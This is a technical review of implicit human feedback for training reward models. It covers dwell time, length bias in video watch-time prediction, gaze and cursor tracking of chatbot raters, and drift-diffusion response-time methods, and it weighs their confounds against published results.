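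Suppose a newcomer spends 30 seconds on every document, while an expert spends 25 seconds on relevant ones and 5 seconds on irrelevant ones. A 20-second threshold would classify all of the expert's documents correctly but would mark all of the newcomer's as relevant. If the proposal is right, this is a problem for chatbots, because people often ask them about things they don't know, and dwell time would be least informative for the users who are least able to spot a poor answer.

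One remedy is to set a different threshold for each kind of task. White and Kelly considered this as well as thresholds fitted to each person, and found that the task thresholds made display time more useful to a search system. They had only seven participants, though, and the participants had labelled their own tasks, but a chatbot developer would usually have to guess the task from the prompt.

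### Duration bias in video recommendation

The closest parallel to the length problem that has been studied in detail comes from short-video apps, which choose what to show next partly by predicting how long a person will watch. People tend to watch longer videos for more time, so ranking by predicted watch time tends to favour them. Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*, using Kuaishou, a Chinese app with more than 320 million daily users. Over eleven months, the app's recommendations shifted progressively towards long videos.

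Their causal graph has four variables: the user ($U$), the video's content and history ($V$), its duration ($D$) and the watch time ($W$). Arrows from $U$ and $V$ to $W$ represent interest, meaning how well the video suits the user. An arrow from $D$ to $W$ represents the extra seconds people spend on the longer of two videos that suit them equally well. An arrow from $D$ to $V$ represents the recommender's tendency to show long videos more often. Longer videos then supply more of the training data, so the next model learns from a skewed sample.

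Zhan and colleagues want to keep the effect of duration on watch time, which they regard as natural, and remove its effect on which videos people see. The standard tool for this is backdoor adjustment:

$$E[W\mid do(U,V)]=\sum_d P(D=d)\;E[W\mid U,V,D=d]$$

The left side is the expected watch time if someone deliberately paired a user with a video, instead of using the pairs the recommender produced. The right side estimates watch time separately at each duration, then averages the estimates, weighted by how common each duration is. In practice, each video has only one duration, so the method replaces the average with an estimate from the video's group, which contains videos of similar length.

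Their method, D2Q, works as follows:

1. Sort the recorded views by the duration of the video and divide them into equal groups, for example thirty.
2. Within each group, replace each watch time with its quantile, which is its rank on a scale from 0 to 1. A value of 0.8 means that the person watched for longer than 80% of the views of similarly long videos.
3. Train a single model on all the groups to predict this quantile from the user and the video, including its duration.
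4. To predict a new watch time in seconds, look up the predicted quantile in the distribution for that video's group.

Suppose the model predicts a quantile of 0.8 for a 20-second video and 0.4 for a three-minute one, and that these correspond to watch times of 19 and 45 seconds. The short video suits the user better by quantile, but the long video is ahead again after the conversion in step 4. This suits Kuaishou, whose goal is total watch time. A developer who wants a measure of interest that doesn't depend on length would have to stop at step 3.

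Zhan and colleagues tested D2Q on about 1.35 billion views. A model that predicted watch time directly ordered 68.4% of pairs of views correctly. D2Q with thirty groups ordered 71.5% correctly, and its average error was 26.5, compared with 28.2 for the direct model. Performance declined with many more groups, because each group's distribution was estimated from fewer views.

Most of the improvement in ordering came from predicting quantiles instead of seconds, not from grouping by duration. With all the videos in a single group, predicting quantiles raised the figure to 70.8%, about four-fifths of the full gain. Quantiles prevent a few very long views from dominating the training, which helps even without correcting for duration. The average error in the single-group version was worse, at 36.5, so accurate predictions in seconds did depend on the grouping.

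In a 24-hour live test, a refined version of D2Q increased total watch time by 0.75% compared with the direct model. Each version served 5% of Kuaishou's users, or more than 15 million people. Likes, follows, shares and comments did not change significantly. The test shows that better predictions made people watch more, but gives no sign that they were more satisfied.

### From duration bias to prediction error

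Some later work on watch time tries to measure interest more directly. *DADF* (Yang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) mentions one method that separates the effects of duration and noise from watch time, and another that estimates how long a person would have watched if the video had not ended. DADF instead corrects the errors of a watch-time model that a company already uses and doesn't want to replace.

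When the researchers grouped views by how long people actually watched, they found that the existing model had overestimated short views and underestimated long ones. Some of this error is unavoidable. If half of a group of similar users will watch for 5 seconds and half for 35, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand, the best prediction of the average is 20 seconds for everyone, which is too high for every short view and too low for every long one.

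DADF is designed to correct only the part of the error that the company could have predicted before the person started watching. For each past view, it divides the actual watch time by the predicted watch time. If the prediction was 20 seconds and the person watched for 10, the factor is 0.5. A second model learns to predict these factors, partly from the outputs of other models that forecast users' behaviour, and DADF multiplies each new watch-time prediction by the predicted factor. The video's duration determines how DADF rescales the factors and which part of the second model handles the video.

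Yang, Lv and colleagues found the same error pattern among videos of similar duration and concluded that duration doesn't explain it. They also state that DADF does not estimate interest independently of duration. Although DADF is newer than D2Q, it therefore doesn't replace D2Q for removing the effect of length from dwell time.

The results support the same reading. Across seven existing models and two public datasets, DADF reduced the average error by 4.3%, but it reduced D2Q's error by only 0.4% on one dataset and less than 0.1% on the other. Uncorrected D2Q also had a smaller error than the direct model with DADF on both datasets. In three live tests, DADF increased the average time spent per device by 0.2% to 0.65%, and the company then used it for all its traffic. As in the earlier Kuaishou test, the main goal was more viewing time.

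### What carries over to text

Comparing answers of similar length also works well here. Suppose the median dwell time is 30 seconds for answers of about 150 words and 70 seconds for answers of about 450 words. The short kettle answer, at 38 seconds, is then above the median for its length, and the padded one, at 56 seconds, is below. Reading all 450 words would take about 112 seconds, so the 70-second median already reflects that many people skim.

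This comparison works better than time per word because it doesn't assume that reading time is proportional to length. It still doesn't help with confusing answers that people reread. The list of shortcuts will also rank low if the other 900-word responses are essays that people read closely, so the developer would need to group responses by task as well as length. Each extra division leaves fewer responses per group, and few developers have as much data as Kuaishou.

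Ranking within groups also discards any difference in quality between the groups. Half the 150-word answers and half the 450-word answers fall below their group's median. If the longer answers are generally better because they include necessary steps, the quantiles will not reflect that.

A video's duration is fixed before the recommender selects it, and Zhan and colleagues draw no arrow from interest to duration in their causal graph. But the length of a response can depend partly on its quality, so the graph can't be applied to responses unchanged, and the argument for adjusting for a video's duration doesn't automatically apply to response length.

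The biggest difference is that reading speed varies, while a video has a fixed playing speed, so 56 seconds of uninterrupted viewing at normal speed corresponds to 56 seconds of content. Someone who spends 56 seconds on a 450-word answer may have read half of it at 240 words a minute and given up. Another person may have gone through the whole answer at 480 words a minute, close to Carver's estimate of 450 for skimming. A third may have read the first 150 words and then reread the first 75.

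The three raters have the same dwell time, time per word and quantile, although one abandoned the answer, one finished it and one got stuck near the start. To tell them apart, a developer needs a record of each rater's position on the page, such as the cursor and gaze data that Chang and colleagues collected alongside reading times.

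## Scrolling, cursor movement and gaze

Position data can distinguish the three raters who each spent 56 seconds on the same answer. A rater whose eyes never pass the middle of the text probably gave up. If a rater's eyes keep returning to the first paragraph, something there was either interesting or unclear. Position shows where raters spent their time but not why, and each way of recording it has its own errors.

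### What each record measures

A scroll log records exactly which part of a text was on the screen at each moment. It is easy to collect, but it doesn't distinguish the lines a person read from those that were only visible. A cursor log records the pointer's exact position, but the pointer tracks hand movement rather than gaze, and many people leave it in a margin while they read.

An eye tracker estimates where on the screen a person is looking. Laboratory trackers usually shine infrared light at the eye and calculate gaze direction from the pupil and the reflection on the cornea. A webcam has no infrared light, so its software estimates gaze from an ordinary picture of the face, after a calibration in which the person looks at or clicks on known points. *What Shapes Participant Data Quality?* (2026) reports a typical webcam error of 3 to 4.5 degrees, or about 3 to 5 cm on a screen 60 cm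 away. Webcam trackers take 12 to 30 readings a second, compared with 100 to 1,000 for infrared systems.

Belopolsky and Perdreau (2026), in *How Well Does Webcam Eye Tracking Work "in the Wild"?*, tested WebGazer, a free webcam tracker, on 101 people using their own computers. Its estimates were about 4.5 cm from the target on average, compared with 2.2 cm for the tracker made by the researchers' own company. They have an interest in that comparison, but the WebGazer figure fits the general range. If lines of text are 1 cm apart, a 4.5 cm error can place a reader's gaze four lines away from where it was. It is much easier to tell which of two wide text boxes someone is looking at.

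Some of this error is systematic. In a larger test of their own tracker with 505 people, Belopolsky and Perdreau found that glasses reduced accuracy in every round. The average error also grew by about 0.6 cm after three minutes of a game that encouraged people to move their heads. If the estimates for one person are always too low on the screen, taking more readings of that person doesn't correct them.

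Reading researchers divide gaze into fixations, brief pauses when the eye takes in text, and saccades, the fast jumps between them. They use the fixations to calculate measures for each word. A reader might, for example, look at the word "mitochondrial" for 0.25 seconds, jump back to the previous word for 0.20 seconds, return to "mitochondrial" for 0.30 seconds and then move on.

| Measure | Definition | Value for "mitochondrial" |
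|---|---|---|
| First fixation duration | Length of the first pause on the word | 0.25 seconds |
| Go-past time | All fixation time from first reaching the word until the eye moves past it to the right | 0.75 seconds |
| Total reading time | All fixation time on the word itself | 0.55 seconds |
| Number of fixations | How many times the eye paused on the word | 2 |
| Fixation proportion | Share of readers who looked at the word at all | Needs several readers |

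Total reading time is narrower than dwell time, which keeps running while the person looks out of the window.

### Why attention is not approval

Like dwell time, gaze time increases with long words and confusing passages, whatever the quality of the answer. Rare words also take longer to recognise, and page layout affects where people start. *Readability Research* (2021) also warns that looking at a word doesn't guarantee the person read or understood it, and that interpreting gaze requires knowing what the reader was trying to do.

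A reader who doesn't fixate on a word may still have read it. *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people reading from left to right take in text up to 14 or 15 letters to the right of the point they are looking at, but only 3 or 4 to the left. They can therefore read a short word without fixating on it.

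The most precise recordings of people comparing chatbot-style responses come from a laboratory study, *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis et al., 2025). It tracked the eyes of 24 people as they judged pairs of responses from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations. Participants read and rated one response, then the other, and then chose between them. The responses averaged 58 words, and participants' eyes skipped about half the words.

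Volunteers wrote the OpenAssistant collection, including the assistant's replies, although the paper describes these responses as language model output. The recordings may therefore not show how people read text from a current model.

The preferred responses had more words, and slightly longer ones. Yet participants spent more time per word on the rejected responses and looked at each word more often. The differences were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. "Preferred" refers to the rankings in the original collection, not to the choices of the eye-tracking participants.

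The same recordings could therefore support opposite conclusions. Suppose a preferred response has 70 words and gets 0.25 seconds of gaze per word, while a rejected one has 45 words and gets 0.28 seconds per word. The preferred response gets more gaze in total, 17.5 seconds against 12.6, so a developer who used total gaze as a label would reward it. A developer who used gaze per word would reward the rejected one.

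Word length can't explain why raters spent more time per word on the rejected responses, because the preferred responses had longer words. The number of words might explain it, since people may skim longer texts more, and the comparison doesn't adjust for response length.

A program that predicts reading measures from text alone also assigned longer total reading times and first fixations to the rejected responses, so part of the difference seems to come from the wording. Among the 107 pairs on which all three readers agreed, the recorded difference remained but the predicted one was no longer statistically significant. Readers may therefore also be reacting to poor answers, for example with confusion, though a sample of this size could miss a small predicted difference.

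With images, people do tend to look more at the one they prefer. Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, recorded the gaze of 30 people across 1,800 choices between AI-generated pictures. Participants looked longer at the pictures they chose and returned to them more often, and gaze predicted the choice 68% of the time. Their eyes moved towards the chosen picture about a second before they made the choice.

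This result may not carry over to text. People can take in most of a picture at a glance, so how long they keep looking is largely up to them. They have to read a text for a while before they can judge it, and that time depends on its length and difficulty.

### How people read responses in IFLLM

Chang and colleagues' IFLLM dataset contains cursor and webcam data from 1,336 tasks. Workers saw two responses side by side in 695 tasks and a single response in the other 641. They chose topics from a list of Wikipedia subjects that the researchers expected them to have heard of but not to know well, and asked open questions about them. Each text box showed an answer from a randomly selected model.

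The website used WebGazer and recorded gaze and cursor positions about ten times a second. At that rate, a fixation of 0.34 seconds, the average first fixation in the OASST-ETC recordings, produces only three or four readings. The researchers used large type and wide line spacing to compensate for the tracker's errors, and they turned away workers whose calibration accuracy was below 70%. Even so, the data show a reader's broad path through a response better than they show which words the reader looked at.

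Workers paid the most attention to early text. When a response was short, they reached the end quickly and reread the text. In longer responses, they advanced more slowly and spent more of their time on the early part. A developer who used gaze to judge sentence quality would therefore tend to favour opening sentences, whatever they contained.

These averages can hide different behaviours. If half the readers of a long response go through it at a steady pace and the other half stop a third of the way down, the average position advances slowly, although no individual reads that way. Chang and colleagues sorted the individual paths into groups and found people who read steadily to the end, people who turned back partway, and people who barely read the response.

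Workers' reading behaviour also depended on where a response appeared on the screen. In the side-by-side tasks, they went through the left response faster than the right. Their gaze concentrated on the opening words of the right response, but on the left it settled on the end of the first line and the beginnings of the next few. The models were randomly assigned to the left and right boxes, so differences in content should largely cancel out.

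The difference in speed may partly reflect reading order. The researchers scaled every session to the same length before averaging. Someone who reads the left response first reaches its end earlier in the session, even if they read both responses at the same speed. Either way, a reward model trained on gaze could learn the effect of position as if it were a preference, unless the developer randomizes which side each response appears on.

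The cursor followed gaze closely only on responses long enough to need scrolling, and scrolling can create such a correlation even if the cursor stays still on the screen. Suppose a worker rests the cursor in the middle of the box and turns the mouse wheel. The text moves under the cursor, so the character beneath it changes from the 200th to the 900th as the worker reads down the response. The cursor's position in the text follows the eyes closely, but it adds little information beyond what a scroll log would provide.

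The instructions also encouraged workers to move the mouse to whatever they were looking at. Ordinary users aren't asked to do this, so their cursors probably follow their eyes less closely. Even with this encouragement, the correlation on short responses was weak, which suggests that the cursor is a poor guide to gaze when users don't need to scroll.

### What IFLLM's rules leave out

The 90-second minimum for a conversation averages 30 seconds for each of three questions, including typing the question, reading the answer and rating it. Many workers would have taken that long anyway, but the rule hides some of the early exits that a developer most wants to observe.

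It could also produce behaviour that looks like interest. A worker who has finished a short answer but still has 20 seconds to fill may read it again. Workers in IFLLM may have reread short responses partly for this reason, or to check the text before answering the rating questions below it. The data don't distinguish these reasons from a wish to reread something good.

The researchers also removed workers who seemed to pay too little attention. They flagged 39 of the 83 workers because their gaze fell inside the response boxes less than 75% of the time on average, or because they typically got through less than 30% of the text. After checking the summaries workers had written of their conversations, they removed 24 people, who had done 9.4% of the tasks.

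This is a sensible way to exclude people who click through a task for the money, but it would also exclude someone who finds the answer in the first quarter of each response and then stops reading, because they would fall below the 30% threshold. So we can't use IFLLM to estimate how often people abandon AI responses, and it probably overstates how much of a response people read.

Whether a worker meets the 75% threshold depends partly on the webcam. If the tracker places a careful reader's gaze 4 cm too far left, many of the gaze points may fall outside the box. Checking written summaries gave such readers some protection.

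Of the remaining workers, 27 completed 80% of the tasks, so the average reading patterns depend heavily on the habits of a small group of experienced online workers.

### Formatting and screen size

Bullets, headings and bold text could change both scrolling and gaze, but no eye-tracking study appears to have isolated their effects in AI responses. In IFLLM, Chang and colleagues randomly told the models to answer in bullet points to see whether structure affects gaze. They compared reading paths by length, number of responses and side of the screen, but published no comparison by format. They did find that knowing whether a model had been told to use bullet points did not help predict which response a worker preferred.

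Even a comparison by format would have mixed the effects of layout and wording, because a model that has to write in bullet points also produces different wording. To isolate the effect of layout, researchers would have to show the same words to some readers as paragraphs and to others as a list.

*Visual Embellishments are Potential Distractions in Double-Column Reading* (2026) studied visual decoration inside paragraphs, though not in chatbot responses, by recording six readers' eyes with a high-resolution tracker. The differences in gaze were small, and readers rated one of the decorated versions lower. The sample is too small to establish how decoration changes gaze in general.

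The effect of layout on scrolling is easier to work out, because much of it is arithmetic. Suppose a laptop window shows 30 lines of 12 words each. A 300-word answer in plain paragraphs takes up 25 lines and needs no scrolling. If the same words form 20 bullet points of 15 words each, every point needs two lines, so the answer takes up 40 lines before any extra spacing, and the rater has to scroll to read it all.

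Screen size has a similar effect. A phone that fits 6 words on a line and 20 lines on the screen shows the plain version as 50 lines. A phone user who reads one sentence and leaves has had 40% of the text on the screen, while a laptop user who does the same has had all of it. If a developer rewards answers whose last line appeared on the screen, the laptop user's visit counts as a success and the phone user's as a failure.

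The effect of formatting on gaze is harder to predict. A heading might lead a reader straight to the relevant part, so that a well-organised answer gets less attention overall. Bold type might draw the eye to a phrase whether or not the phrase deserves attention. Both effects are plausible but remain guesses for AI responses. A developer can at least record the window size and the number of lines displayed, and compare only visits where these were similar.

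### GazeReward: predicting gaze from text

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues call their method of training a reward model with predicted gaze GazeReward. It works as follows:

1. Give the prompt and response to a separate model that predicts how long people would look at each word. Researchers trained this model earlier, on recordings of people reading ordinary texts, and GazeReward leaves it unchanged.
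2. Pass the predictions through a small neural network that converts them into the format in which the reward model represents text.
3. Combine them with the text. One version, GazeConcat, puts the gaze information in front of the text, between special markers. Another, GazeAdd, adds it to the representation of each piece of text.
4. Train the reward model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with the usual Bradley–Terry method.

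Lopez-Cardona and colleagues tried two gaze predictors, one that estimates only total reading time and one that estimates all five measures in the table above. They tested the method on OpenAssistant and on HelpSteer2, a set of responses that annotators scored for helpfulness, and compared it with reward models that received only the text.

| Dataset | Starting model | Accuracy with text only | Best accuracy with predicted gaze |
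|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9% | 70.2% |
| OpenAssistant | Llama 3 8B | 65.5% | 71.5% |
| OpenAssistant | Mistral 7B | 66.3% | 71.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 54.7% | 62.3% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 62.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 58.7% |

The paper's reported gains of more than 10% are relative. The largest in the table, from 53.3% to 62.4%, is a relative gain of 17% but an absolute gain of 9.1 percentage points. The right-hand column also shows the best of several versions, which slightly overstates the method's performance. But all 30 combinations of dataset, starting model and gaze features did better than the text-only model, so a lucky choice of version can't explain the whole result.

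The text-only models were weak, however. On HelpSteer2, they did little better than chance. On RewardBench, a wider test of reward models, the text-only Mistral model chose correctly 41.2% of the time, worse than chance, and adding predicted gaze raised this to 60.5%. The models were fairly small and had trained on about 6,000 pairs, so it is unclear how much a stronger reward model would gain from predicted gaze.

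### What can predicted gaze add?

The gaze features in GazeReward are calculated from the same text that the reward model already receives. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ the two responses, and $g$ the predicted gaze for both. Once the texts are known, $g$ is fixed, so

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, y_1, y_2, g)=P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, y_1, y_2)$$

In principle, then, predicted gaze adds no information about which response a person will prefer.

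But a reward model doesn't make perfect use of its text, especially after training on a few thousand pairs. The gaze predictor has learned from recordings of human readers which words tend to slow people down, so its features can give the reward model information that it could derive from the text but may not have learned to. If this explanation is right, the features should help most when preference data are scarce.

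Other studies fit this explanation. *Pre-Trained Language Models Augmented with Synthetic Scanpaths for Natural Language Understanding* (2023) gave a language model artificial gaze paths, again generated from text. The model achieved results comparable to those with recorded human paths, and the potential benefit was larger when training data were limited. In *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*, Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025) found that predicted gaze made RLHF training converge faster, while final performance stayed the same or improved slightly.

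The higher accuracy could also arise because the extra network and inputs make training easier, whatever the inputs contain. Shuffling the predicted reading times among the words, or replacing them with random numbers, would test this, but Lopez-Cardona and colleagues report neither control. Higher accuracy also doesn't show which property of the text the reward model has learned to use. Predicted reading time depends partly on word length and difficulty, so the model could be using it as a proxy for either.

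Lee and colleagues changed how GazeReward represents attention. The original method assigns each predicted reading time to a single token, which is a word or part of a word. Since readers also take in nearby text, Lee and colleagues spread each value over the neighbouring tokens. The share that passes from token $j$ to token $i$ is proportional to

$$k_{j\to i}=\exp\left(-\frac{(i-j)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

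Here $\sigma$ sets the width of the spread. It has separate values for tokens to the left and right, which the reward model learns during training. In one setting the average values were 0.80 on the left and 3.47 on the right, so the next token to the right receives 96% as much as the central token, and the next one to the left receives 46%. The method then rescales the shares so that the total reading time stays the same.

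In that setting, which used OpenAssistant, accuracy rose from 69.2% to 74.8%. The 69.2% is the accuracy of GazeReward, not of a text-only model, and it varied widely between training runs (standard deviation 4.9 points). When Lee and colleagues added the gaze values to the text instead of placing them in front of it, the gain was only about 2 points.

The wider spread to the right matches how people read, but the gain hardly depends on it. A version with the same learned width on both sides reached 74.2%, 0.6 points lower and well within the variation between runs. On HelpSteer2, the learned spread was wider on the left, the opposite of the human pattern, and accuracy still rose by about 3 points.

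Lee and colleagues accept that asymmetry can't account for the whole improvement. They suggest that spreading the values makes the model less sensitive to errors in any one token's prediction. That benefit would come from smoothing and need not involve human attention. Applying the same smoothing to plain word lengths would show whether the reading data matter at all.

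## Hesitation, decision time and differences between raters

Response time includes reading as well as hesitation, so methods that treat fast choices as strong preferences have to separate the two. They also have to allow for some raters being generally slower than others.

### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model, a standard model of choice in psychology, explains why strong preferences should lead to fast decisions. It describes a decision as the accumulation of evidence in a running total, which starts at zero, halfway between boundaries at $+a$ and $-a$. Evidence for response A raises the total, evidence for response B lowers it, and random noise moves it in both directions. The rater chooses A if the total reaches $+a$ first and B if it reaches $-a$ first.

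After $\tau$ seconds the total is

$$W_\tau = v\tau + B_\tau$$

The drift $v$ is how much more the rater values A than B, and $B_\tau$ is random noise whose variance grows by one each second. Two formulas follow, one for the choice and one for the mean decision time:

$$P(\text{A})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}} \qquad\qquad E[T]=\frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

When $v$ is zero, the mean decision time is $a^2$. The formula for the choice is the Bradley–Terry model again, with a score difference of $2av$. The drift-diffusion model therefore keeps the usual account of choices and adds a prediction about time. With $a=3$, it gives the following values:

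| Drift $v$ | Chance of choosing A | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 9.0 seconds |
| 0.1 | 65% | 8.7 seconds |
| 0.5 | 95% | 5.4 seconds |
| 1 | 99.8% | 3.0 seconds |
| 2 | Over 99.99% | 1.5 seconds |

The last two rows show why response times are appealing. Raters with drifts of 1 and 2 both choose A almost every time, so you can't tell from their choices who has the stronger preference, but the rater with a drift of 1 takes twice as long.

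A single decision time is still a noisy measure. In the model, decision times at a drift of 0.5 have a standard deviation of about 3.9 seconds, so a rater with a moderate preference will sometimes choose very quickly.

Decision time also depends on the boundary, which represents caution. If two raters have equally strong preferences, both with a drift of 0.5, a hasty one with $a=2$ takes 3.0 seconds on average and a cautious one with $a=4$ takes 7.7 seconds.

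### Reading takes longer than deciding

In the table, raising the drift from 0.5 to 2 saves 3.9 seconds. If one pair of responses is 200 words longer than another, a rater who reads 240 words a minute needs an extra 50 seconds to read it, almost thirteen times as long as the saving.

Psychologists call the part of the response time that isn't spent deciding non-decision time. *Preference Learning with Response Time* notes that studies of choices between images often treat it as a constant, but that in language tasks it may depend on the text. The paper also derives a simple formula that shows how much this matters. If $Y$ is $+1$ when the rater chooses A and $-1$ when the rater chooses B, then

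$$v = a\,\frac{E[Y]}{E[T]}$$

Suppose a developer subtracts the same reading time from every response time, and this amount is right for a short pair but 50 seconds too small for a long one. If the short pair has a drift of 0.5, the mean time left after subtraction is 5.4 seconds, and the formula correctly returns 0.5. If the long pair has a drift of 2, the mean time left is 51.5 seconds, and the formula returns about 0.06. The preference in the long pair then appears about an eighth as strong as the one in the short pair, although it is actually four times as strong.

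Asking raters to press a button when they finish reading may not solve this, because people start to form an opinion while they read. A rater who finds a serious error in the opening paragraph may decide long before the end, and the pause after reading would then be short regardless of how strong the preference was. In the model, decision time starts once the rater has taken in both options, but with long texts there may be no such starting point.

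### The theoretical case for response time

If the model holds, response times can make preference data much more informative. *Preference Learning with Response Time* considers linear reward functions, which add up weighted features of a response. When the rewards are large, nearly all choices go the same way, and the error of a reward model trained only on choices grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. Adding response times reduces this to polynomial growth.

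Applying the formula for $v$ directly would be fragile, because it divides by a mean time that the developer has to estimate. The paper's method therefore works in two stages. It makes a rough estimate $\tilde r$ of the preference and a rough estimate $t$ of the mean decision time, then fits the final reward $r$ by minimising

$$E\left[\big(Y-(T-t)\,\tilde r-r\,t\big)^2\right]$$

Here $a$ is set to 1. If the true preference is $r_0$ and the true mean time is $t_0$, the error in the final estimate is

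$$r-r_0=(\tilde r-r_0)\left(1-\frac{t_0}{t}\right)$$

This multiplies one error by the other. If both rough estimates are 10% too high, the final one is only about 1% too high, whereas dividing by the wrong mean time would make it 9% too low. But this protects only against a poor estimate of the mean. If the recorded times consist mostly of reading, the method cannot detect this. The paper's main results assume that non-decision time is known. The paper adds that small errors in non-decision time have little effect, but an error of 50 seconds is large when the decision takes five seconds.

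The method also assumes that everyone has the same reward function, apart from differences that the features describe. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. They want to estimate the average preference of a varied population in which each anonymous rater may have made only one choice.

Choices alone can give the wrong answer to that question. Suppose 60% of raters mildly prefer A, with a drift of 0.5, and 40% strongly prefer B, with a drift of $-2$. With $a=3$, about 57% of choices go to A, yet the average drift is $0.6\times0.5-0.4\times2=-0.5$, which favours B. This can be detected from decision times, because raters who choose A take 5.4 seconds on average and those who choose B take about 1.8.

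Echenique and colleagues convert each response time into a weight, which is large for fast choices and close to zero for very slow ones. They count the weight as positive if the rater chose A and negative if the rater chose B, and take the average. They prove that this average approaches the true mean drift as the data grow. The weights depend on the boundary, which they estimate from the fastest responses.

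The two guarantees rest on different assumptions:

| | *Preference Learning with Response Time* | Echenique and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Drift-diffusion | Drift-diffusion |
| Preferences | The same for all raters, given the features | May differ, but not in a way related to which pairs a rater sees |
| Boundary | Shared by all raters | Shared by all raters, but may be unknown |
| Non-decision time | Known | None, or one constant for every choice |

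A shared boundary assumes that all raters are equally cautious, which is a strong assumption. Echenique and colleagues show that if caution varies, their estimated boundary approaches the boundary of the least cautious rater. They suggest estimating a separate boundary for each known group, such as each task type or annotation interface.

They also recognise that longer responses are harder to compare, and propose adding a feature for this to the drift. This only partly solves the problem, because drift has a direction. The added feature makes the rater more likely to choose one of the two responses, whereas two long responses of equal length take more time to read without making either more likely to be chosen.

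Neither paper tests its method on people reading text. *Preference Learning with Response Time* simulated all its response times, including those for a dataset of real AI-generated images. Echenique and colleagues used 13,793 real choices that 98 people made between a smaller reward today and a larger one after a delay of up to a year. With 5,000 choices, the direction of the estimated preference differed from an average calculated person by person by about 4 degrees using response times and 6 to 7 degrees using choices alone. Response times improved the estimate, but the questions contained only two amounts and a delay, so participants had almost nothing to read.

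### ResponseRank in simulations

Kaufmann and colleagues designed ResponseRank to assume only that, within a suitable group of comparisons, faster choices tend to reflect stronger preferences. A group might contain the comparisons by one rater, or those by one rater on texts of similar length.

After sorting a group from fastest to slowest, the method adds an artificial item with a strength of zero at the end and trains the reward model to make that order probable. Let $s_1$ be the difference in score between the chosen and rejected responses in the faster of two comparisons, and $s_2$ the difference in the slower one. The probability of the order is

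$$P=\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1}\times\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}$$

The 1 in each denominator comes from the artificial item. If $s_1=2$ and $s_2=0.5$, the probability is 46%. If the model swaps the two values, so that the slower choice has the larger difference, the probability falls to 14%. Negative values also lower the probability, so the model still learns which response the rater chose.

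Kaufmann and colleagues tested this on simulated comparisons with known preference strengths. To represent raters of different speeds, they divided the comparisons into five groups and multiplied all the decision times in each group by a random number. They measured success with a distance correlation, which compares the true gaps in value between items with the gaps the model predicts. It ranges from 0, when the model has learned nothing about the relative sizes of the gaps, to 1, when it has learned them perfectly.

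The table gives the average results of 100 trials, each with 50 training comparisons:

| Rater speeds | How the simulation produced choices and times | Choices only | Times ranked within groups | Times pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Without randomness | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Different | Bradley–Terry choices, noisy times | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Different | Drift-diffusion | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
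| Same | Without randomness | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Same | Bradley–Terry choices, noisy times | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Same | Drift-diffusion | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

When the simulated raters worked at different speeds, pooling their times was worse than ignoring time. The pooled model treated slow raters' strong preferences as weak ones and predicted fewer choices correctly. In the drift-diffusion simulation, accuracy was 76.3% with choices only, 77.7% with ranking within groups and 69.9% with pooling. One passage in the paper describes pooling as slightly better than the baseline, but the paper's tables show the opposite.

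When all raters had the same speed, pooling made results only slightly worse in two of the three simulations. In the drift-diffusion simulation, ranking within groups still did better, possibly because shorter rankings are less sensitive to noisy times.

The simulations favour the method because a group's random multiplier changes all its times by the same factor. This leaves their order within the group unchanged, so ranking removes the multiplier completely. The simulated raters also had nothing to read, so text length could not affect the times.

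### Why response time did not help on MultiPref

MultiPref, the collection of real text comparisons, provides a test of whether the method still works when raters have to read. Each of its 10,461 pairs has four annotations, two by people with a graduate degree in a relevant subject and two by other crowdworkers. It also records how long each annotation took.

Kaufmann and colleagues grouped the comparisons by annotator and by eight ranges of text length. Because they expected the times to be noisy, they ranked only two comparisons at a time. They repeated the training 30 times and measured performance on held-out MultiPref pairs and on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark for reward models.

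| Information used in training | MultiPref accuracy | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 70.9% | 52.6% |
| Choices and response times | 72.4% | 47.2% |
| Choices and a random order | 72.2% | 47.7% |
| Choices and the strength that annotators stated | 73.9% | 53.2% |

Response times did no better than a random order. Both beat ordinary training on MultiPref, probably because they reduced overfitting, since ordinary training reached 74.2% there when stopped after two passes through the data instead of three. On RewardBench 2, response times lowered the score by more than 5 points. A poor measure of preference strength can therefore do harm even when the choices are unchanged.

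The correlations in the data help explain this. The true strength of a preference is unknown, so Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement among the four annotators as a stand-in. If the theory held, longer decision times would go with weaker agreement.

| Quantities compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Time and agreement, all annotators together | −0.05 |
| Time and agreement, within each annotator | −0.08 |
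| Time and agreement, within each annotator and length group | −0.05 |
| Time and length, within each annotator | +0.47 |
| Length and agreement, within each annotator | −0.07 |

Comparing each annotator only with themselves slightly strengthened the small relation between time and agreement, as expected if annotators work at different speeds. But grouping the texts by length as well weakened it again. Annotators took much more time over longer texts and agreed slightly less about them, so much of the relation came from length.

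Kaufmann and colleagues suspect the extra questions, which asked annotators to state how strong their preference was, compare the responses for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and give reasons. Someone with a clear preference might have more to write and so take longer, which would make a strong preference look weak. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that response times may work better when people make one simple choice.

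They tested other groupings too, and changing the number of length groups made little difference. But with 32 length groups per annotator, 42% of comparisons had no other comparison in their group, so their times provided no information.

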